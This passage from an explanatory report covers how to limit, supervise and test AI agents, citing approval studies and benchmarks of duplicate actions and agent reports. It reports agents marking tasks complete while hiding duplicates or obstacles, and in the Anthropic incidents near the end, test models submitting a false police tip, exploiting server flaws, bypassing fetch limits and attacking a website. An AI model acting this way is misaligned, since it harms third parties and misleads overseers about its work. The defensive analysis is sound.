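A narrower credential stops more mistakes. If a token works only for order 1182, the agent can't use it to refund order 1128, though it can still refund order 1182 twice. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, points out that an agent can stay within its permissions and still do more than the user wanted. Agents also look for another way when they are denied permission, so a narrow credential fails as a limit if the agent can get a broader one, as the PocketOS agent could.

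Separate accounts have the same weakness if the agent can access the live system's login details, as it could in the database loss that Wisp traced. A separate account also can't protect the live system if the agent has to work on it.

Delayed deletion doesn't require anyone to foresee the mistake. The service hides the data at once but erases it only after a set time, such as Railway's 48 hours. This takes some storage, and the agent must not have permission to end the delay early. The delay doesn't help with payments or emails, and it doesn't help with overwritten records unless the service also keeps old versions.

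A dry run performs a command's checks and reports what the command would change, without changing anything. Trofimov and Novikov list dry runs and price quotes as ways for an agent to test a condition, such as a budget, before it commits. Software can then apply a simple rule to the result, such as blocking any command that would delete more than ten records. The preview is reliable only if the tool calculates it the same way as the real change and the data stays the same in between. A version check, like the one for the kettle stock, can confirm that the data hasn't changed.

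A "spending cap" can limit either what a company pays to use a model or how much money an agent can move. Many companies set the first kind. Microsoft explains that a monthly cap of this kind can't stop a runaway agent, because the system adds up the spending after the run has finished. It also doesn't limit how much the agent refunds, since a call that refunds $4,000 uses about as many tokens as one that refunds $40.

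A cap on the money the agent moves is more useful, but the payment service has to subtract each amount from what remains of the cap before it pays. Suppose $100 remains and the agent issues three $40 refunds at the same time. If the service checks all three against the $100 before subtracting anything, it pays out $120. Even a working cap allows errors up to its limit. With a daily cap of $500, an agent can still issue the same $40 refund 12 times.

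### What people approve

Asking a person to approve an action can catch mistakes that a fixed rule can't describe, but only if the request shows what the action will do. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval requests in current products show a raw command on a single line. Requests to edit files are often clearer because they show the text before and after the change.

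*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. User review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request didn't make the effect clear. One request showed only `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code is in the script. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they don't show how often approval works.

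Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Of these, 63% required approval or a warning before risky actions, and 53% restricted what the agent could access. But 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. For individual types of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets to 36% for contacting the internet or other outside services.

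Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code weren't reliably more careful about its actions. Among them, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either, since the share was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43% among those who didn't. That gap persisted after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who inspected the changed lines of code, however, were less likely to approve destructive commands, access to secrets and changes to production settings without close review. Developers reported their own habits, and the sample wasn't representative.

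Some of the carelessness probably develops with practice. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports that approval rose and scrutiny declined over time among 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes from agents. Approval might also have risen because the agents' code improved, and reviewing finished code isn't the same as approving an action. Still, a harness shouldn't treat 50 approvals in a row as evidence that the user wants the 51st action to run automatically.

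### The time that approval takes

Yan measured accuracy and time in an experiment with 113 people who don't work in software. Each person supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were needed for the assigned tasks and seven, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, went beyond them.

| Method | Requests per person | Total time | Out-of-scope actions that ran |
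|---|---|---|---|
| The person approves every action | 18.0 | 142 s | 40% |
| A model allows some actions and refers the rest to the person | 10.0 | 120 s | 46% |
| The person sets four standing rules in advance | 10.9 | 129 s | 60% |

People in the first group took about 8 seconds per request. The second group took about 12 seconds but rejected no more of the out-of-scope actions, although the model had referred all seven to them. Having fewer requests to answer therefore didn't make people stricter over such a short session.

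The standing rules did worst because most of them left the decision to the participant. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They then approved two thirds of the out-of-scope actions they were asked about. Yan doesn't establish why, but participants may have assumed that their rules had already filtered out the bad requests.

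The 40% figure somewhat overstates the danger, because no real money or data was at stake and some of the extra actions were harmless. In the first group, 88% allowed a call to the airport to confirm the flight, and only 21% allowed a public post that the user was travelling. But 35% let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet that nobody had asked it to delete.

Approving 100 actions at eight seconds each takes about 13 minutes, not counting the time before the person notices each request. During that wait, the agent can't do anything that depends on the answer.

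### Checking only the expensive mistakes

A harness can save most of this time by requesting approval only when a mistake would be costly. Let *p* be the chance that a call is wrong, *d* the share of wrong calls that a check stops, *L* the loss from a wrong call, and *c* the cost of the check. The check is worthwhile if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose one call in 100 is wrong and a person catches 60% of wrong calls, as in Yan's first group. Eight seconds of review at $30 an hour costs about 7 cents, so approval pays for itself when a mistake would cost more than about $11. Approval never pays for itself on a search that reveals nothing private. If only one call in 1,000 is wrong, the threshold rises to about $110. Including the cost of mistakenly blocking correct calls would raise it further.

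*SABER* (2025), an analysis of failed runs, provides some evidence that failures cluster in the small share of steps that change something. In tests with airline and shop customers, it found that each additional wrong write cut the odds of success by up to 92% for the airline and 96% for the shop, while wrong reads had little or no effect. A 92% cut in the odds would lower an agent's chance of success from 80% to 24%.

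Part of this contrast comes from scoring only the final state of the database. A wrong write almost always counts as a failure, while a wrong read counts only if it leads to a wrong write. The score therefore excludes disclosures like those in the Medicare case.

*SABER* then added a check before each write, reminders of the rules before risky steps, and a way to remove clutter from the conversation. With these changes, one Qwen model's success rate rose by 28% in relative terms on the airline tasks and 11% on the shop tasks, while Claude's rose by 9% and 7%. These gains come from all three changes together, so they don't show how much the checks contributed.

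*SWE-VERIFIER* compared different places for the check in coding tasks. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), checking means comparing alternative actions before the agent takes one.

| When the system checks | Steps checked | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| As the agent finishes its work | 4% | 76.6% |
| While it writes the fix | 9% | 76.2% |
| Every fifth step | 21% | 75.0% |

The differences are small, and some may be noise, but checking five times as many steps brought no benefit. Checking 4% of steps still raised the total cost by 29%. The success rates measure solved tasks, not prevented damage, so a company that wants to protect its data can't simply adopt the cheapest schedule. A database deletion may happen long before a final check.

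Checking every action can leave tasks unfinished, because a blocked agent still has to find a permitted way to complete them. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) added checks to agents doing the same kinds of airline and shop tasks. The checks stopped up to 94% of the actions that broke the rules, but the agents rarely went on to complete the task safely.

Limiting an agent's checks can also be dangerous if it can still act after using them up. *Safe Under Budget?* limited how often a small model could look for evidence while using simulated websites. With a partial allowance, the agent could still act but couldn't check everything it needed to tell whether its actions were safe, and it sometimes finished tasks without the required evidence. A gate that blocked such actions until the agent had the evidence reduced unsafe completions, but the agent also gave up more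 often when its allowance was tight. A harness with a limited budget should therefore reserve enough checks for the remaining writes, and refer the task to a person when it can't.

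## Testing agents and checking what they report

A developer has to test which mistakes an agent makes to know where limits and approvals are worthwhile. Testing a text model is fairly simple because the reply is the whole product. If the question is 17 × 23, a grader can check whether the reply gives 391, even a year later. An agent's reply only describes what happened elsewhere. To grade the actions, the tester has to examine the services the agent used, where a later action may have hidden an earlier one.

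### One run, three verdicts

In the earlier example, an agent has to charge a customer $40 for order 1207. In one run, the first request times out, although the payment service has charged the card. The agent charges the card again, then lists the charges, finds two and refunds one. It ends with the message "I've charged the customer $40 for order 1207." A tester could grade this run in three ways.

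| What the tester grades | What it contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The final message | One charge of $40 | The task is done and nobody needs to follow up |
| The final state of the database | $40 paid, after the refund | The customer has paid the right amount |
| The effect ledger | Two charges and a refund | The agent charged the customer twice and repaired it |

The second verdict depends on what the tester compares. The run passes if the grader adds up what the customer has paid, but fails if the grader compares the database row by row with the one a correct run would leave, because the extra charge and the refund show up as differences. Checking the ledger, which records every effect as it happens, gives the same verdict whichever comparison the tester uses, even if the service later deletes the refunded charge from its tables.

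### From emulated tools to final states

Early testers needed to avoid real effects without building a copy of every service. ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues described in 2023, used a language model to simulate the tools. When the agent called a bank transfer tool, the emulating model wrote a plausible reply without contacting a bank. Another model then read the transcript and graded how risky the agent's actions were. This lets testers try dangerous tools without building them, including tools that don't exist yet. But the emulator may give a balance that contradicts an earlier one, and the grade is a model's judgment of the transcript, which may also be wrong.

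In 2024, τ-bench and AppWorld used working software instead and graded the final state of its data. AppWorld, by Trivedi and colleagues, simulates everyday apps such as email and payments. An agent can take any route to the goal, but it gets no credit if it also makes changes that nobody requested.

Neither test was designed around lost replies, and without them an agent has little reason to repeat a write. Li included episodes without faults in LIMBO, and the models duplicated nothing in them, so a ledger would have made no difference there. The newer tests of 2026 combine a ledger with faults that the tester injects.

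### Counting what happened and what remains

LIMBO's grader uses two scores. For each effect *j* the task requires, let *rⱼ* be the number required, *xⱼ* the number that occurred during the episode, and *ℓⱼ* the number still in place at the end.

- Task success requires *ℓⱼ* ≥ *rⱼ* for every effect, with no damage to unrelated records.
- Exactly-once success also requires *xⱼ* ≤ *rⱼ* for every effect.

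In the run above, *r* = 1, *x* = 2 and *ℓ* = 1, so the agent succeeds at the task but not exactly once. The rule about damage matters in one of LIMBO's templates, where the agent has to refund a duplicate charge and keep the original. Refunding the original instead leaves the customer with the same total but counts as damage.

The grader also has to wait for every outstanding request to finish, as LIMBO does before it grades an episode. A tester who read the ledger as soon as the agent sent its final message would pass a run in which the first charge arrives a minute later.

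Li checked the test with 31 unit tests, using scripted agents whose correct results are known in advance. For example, a script that always retries with the same key should never create a duplicate, while one that retries blindly should create a duplicate only if the original write took effect. These checks matter because a bug in the grader can easily be mistaken for a finding about the model.

The table compares the two scores on episodes with a fault for the four models that Li ran under every recovery method. The last column adds the wrapper that silently repeats failed requests.

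| Model | Task success | Exactly-once success | Exactly-once success with silent retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 79% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 77% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 74% | 51% |
| MAI-Code 1.1 Flash | 100% | 59% | 48% |

Task success stays at 100% with the silent retries too. A tester using only that score could not tell the strongest of these models from the weakest, or a harness that leaves duplicates in a quarter of episodes from one that leaves them in half.

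A careful comparison of final states would miss less than the gap of 21 to 41 points suggests. LIMBO's task success requires only that enough effects remain, so a run that leaves two charges on the customer's card still passes. A row-by-row comparison would catch the extra charge, as well as a second announcement that is still online. It would miss only duplicates that somebody undid without leaving a trace, and these are probably few, because an agent rarely undoes a duplicate it hasn't noticed. Most of the gap therefore comes from not counting extra effects, and a tester can fix much of it without a full ledger.

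### A good result from a bad decision

Even with a perfect ledger, grading can reward luck. If the first request happened to get lost, all three grading methods pass an agent that retried without checking whether it had gone through. Liu and colleagues address this in RetryBench by replaying each decision in all three situations from the "Fix race" example.

GPT-5.6 Luna made 40 decisions with a "candidate recovery key" in its input, and each was replayed in three situations, for 120 replays. In 41 of these, exactly one effect existed at the end and the recovery counted as complete. Thirty came from the ten decisions in which Luna reused the right key, which works in all three situations. The other 11 came from retries with the wrong key, each of which worked only in the situation where the original attempt had failed. A test that included only that situation would have passed all 21 retries.

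Counting duplicates alone doesn't show whether an agent recovers safely, because an agent that never retries creates none. Luna created no duplicates whether the extra key was called an "alternative key string" or an "unrelated key string", but it recovered safely far less often when the key was called "unrelated".

Liu and colleagues note that RetryBench's outcome score doesn't measure whether a model was justified in claiming completion. A model can stop and mark the recovery complete without any evidence that the action took place. In two of the three situations, this leaves exactly one effect, so the run gets full marks for its outcome. To check the claim, a tester has to grade the report separately from the result.

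### What "completed" is worth

Agents in LIMBO end each episode by calling a `finish` tool with a status and a list of operations whose outcomes they consider uncertain. Software can therefore compare this report with the ledger without interpreting prose.

The main comparison of models produced 1,279 episodes with at least one duplicate. The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of them (95% interval 78% to 96%), and in 80% it also listed nothing as uncertain, so someone reading the report would have no reason to look for a second charge.

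A short calculation shows how little such a report is worth. In the episodes behind the table above, about 28% contained a duplicate. Suppose that agents report "completed" in 90% of those and in every episode without a duplicate. The chance that a task reported as completed contains a duplicate is then

0.28 × 0.9 / (0.28 × 0.9 + 0.72 × 1) ≈ 26%

Reading the agent's report lowers the estimated chance of a duplicate only from 28% to 26%. LIMBO puts a fault in each of these episodes, so duplicates would be far rarer in ordinary use, but the report would be just as little help in detecting them.

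### Not knowing and not telling

An agent can give a false report because it lacked the facts or because it left them out. To tell which happened, the tester has to compare the report with both the ledger and the agent's input.

| What happened | What the agent's input contained | What a report of plain success means |
|---|---|---|
| The network delivered a charge twice | One success message | The agent had no sign of the duplicate |
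| A first charge arrived late, after the agent had checked and retried | A timeout, an empty list and a success message | The agent had a reason for doubt and left it out |
| The agent sent an email again after error 500, without checking | An error and a success message | The agent had a reason for doubt and left it out |
| The agent refunded its own duplicate charge | Both charges and the refund | The agent left out part of what it did |
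| A file that the task needed was missing | An error naming the file | The agent left out a known obstacle |

Li's 90% combines several of these rows, so it isn't a rate of lying. Judging by the duplicate rates for each fault, redelivery caused a little under half of the 1,279 episodes with a duplicate, and in those "completed" was a fair summary of everything the agent had received. Even if all of those agents listed nothing as uncertain, they would make up only part of the 80% that did so. By this estimate, in at least a third of all the episodes with a duplicate, the agent received a timeout or an error but reported no doubts, although `finish` gave it a place to record them.

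OpenAI has tested for omissions like the one in the last row. Its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions to its coding agent, Codex. An agent's actions can thus improve while its reports get worse, and a single combined score would hide this.

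OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this subject under the heading "Blocker Deception", which suggests intent. The evidence shows only that the model sometimes failed to report obstacles it had information about. When an instruction to mention obstacles worked, the model must already have had that information, because the instruction couldn't supply it. But this doesn't show whether the model was trying to mislead or had a habit of writing tidy summaries, because a direct instruction could change either.

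The remedy for the person who relies on the report is much the same in both cases. The harness can use its record of tool calls to write the factual part of the report, listing every write, error, repeat, and outcome that is still unknown. Li recommends that harnesses show this uncertainty to both the model and the user. Such a list would reveal the problem in every row of the table except the first, since the harness also receives only one success message after a redelivery. Someone has to compare the list with the payment service's own records to find that duplicate.

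### When the test reaches real people

On 18 July 2026, in an Anthropic evaluation, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia, on a real police site with a form for tips, and the model filled in the form. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the model wrote that the sender remembered seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect.

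The model's instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but didn't mention submitting forms. Based on the transcript, Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone. That distinction mattered little to the recipient. A text model asked for an example tip would have produced the same sentence, but nobody would have received it.

The false tip did little damage. The police found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). But Anthropic didn't discover the submission until 28 September, 72 days after it was made, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable.

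The delay is unsurprising for a test without a ledger. Anthropic had transcripts of what its model sent, but transcripts help only if someone searches them, and they don't show what the recipient did with a submission. The police had to check their own records to find that out.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, groups the cases into four types:

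- running commands on a server through a basic software flaw,
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website,
- getting around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and
- using link shorteners to get around limits in the model's tool for fetching web pages.

The company judged the real-world impact minimal. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies, which it notified.

Several cases began with a test that didn't work as planned. In one, an unreleased research model was supposed to use a practice copy of a government form. The copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, and the model submitted the real form instead. In another, the testers told Claude Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission. It submitted several times because it expected one more confirmation page. An instruction to stop before the last step works only if the agent can recognise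 that step, and websites don't always label it.

Other cases resemble the workarounds in the Medicare portal. In one, Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in a script on the server, and used it to run commands and finish its calculation. Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that the model works around a restriction when it can't complete the task as given, and notes that many of the tasks were unclear or impossible. Impossible tasks are useful for testing whether an agent will stop and say it can't finish, but they are also the most likely to lead it to try a workaround.

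More serious incidents had already become known in July. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake connected it to the internet. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public collection, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs.

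Anthropic tested whether the false information about the simulation caused the attacks by editing a transcript to make it clearer that Mythos 5 was not in a simulation. The model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions. A network that blocks outside traffic would have prevented the attacks, but this one transcript suggests that a correct prompt alone would not have.

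### Moving the tests offline

Anthropic had already cut off live internet access for some high-risk and cybersecurity evaluations. In October it extended the cutoff to all its internal evaluations, until it can confirm that its security and monitoring reliably catch such behaviour. It dropped some public tests, moved others offline and restricted what the model can do with its web tools. It also built measures to detect and block these actions. In testing, they stopped every reported case, but Anthropic already knew about those cases, so this is weak evidence that the measures would stop new ones.

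An isolated test is safer but less realistic. Public tests of web search normally run on the live internet, where pages change and the agent can follow any link. An offline version contains only saved pages. An agent that takes a sensible but unexpected route will find pages missing, and the tester may record this as the agent's failure. A copy of a form may also accept any entry, whereas the real one might demand a fee or reject it. The tester then can't see how the agent responds to a refusal, which is often the purpose of the test.

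Testers could keep more of the real web with a partial cutoff, which lets the agent fetch live pages but blocks and records every form it submits. This would have stopped the Philadelphia tip, but it would not reliably stop cases where the fetch itself is the wrong action. In one such case, Claude Mythos 5 took working access tokens from a settings file that a local government's map sends to every browser, and used them to query the map's server directly. Even shortening a link stores a new record with another company.

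Isolation may also change how the model behaves. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra, and argues that test results will become more misleading over time. If a model is more careful when its input looks like a test, its scores overstate how careful it will be in real use. A model may also recognise a test without behaving differently. A tester can measure the effect by rerunning the same task with the signs of a test removed, much as Anthropic did with its edited transcript.

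For many tasks, testers can let an agent act on real services in ways that affect only the testers. A shop can give the agent a real mailbox and a real payment card that the shop owns, and have a colleague act as the customer. The card statement and the colleague's inbox then provide a record of what the agent did, including the effects of faults that no designer thought to simulate. This works only when the testers can control both ends of the service. They can't control the receiving end of a police tip line, for example, so they have to use a copy of it.
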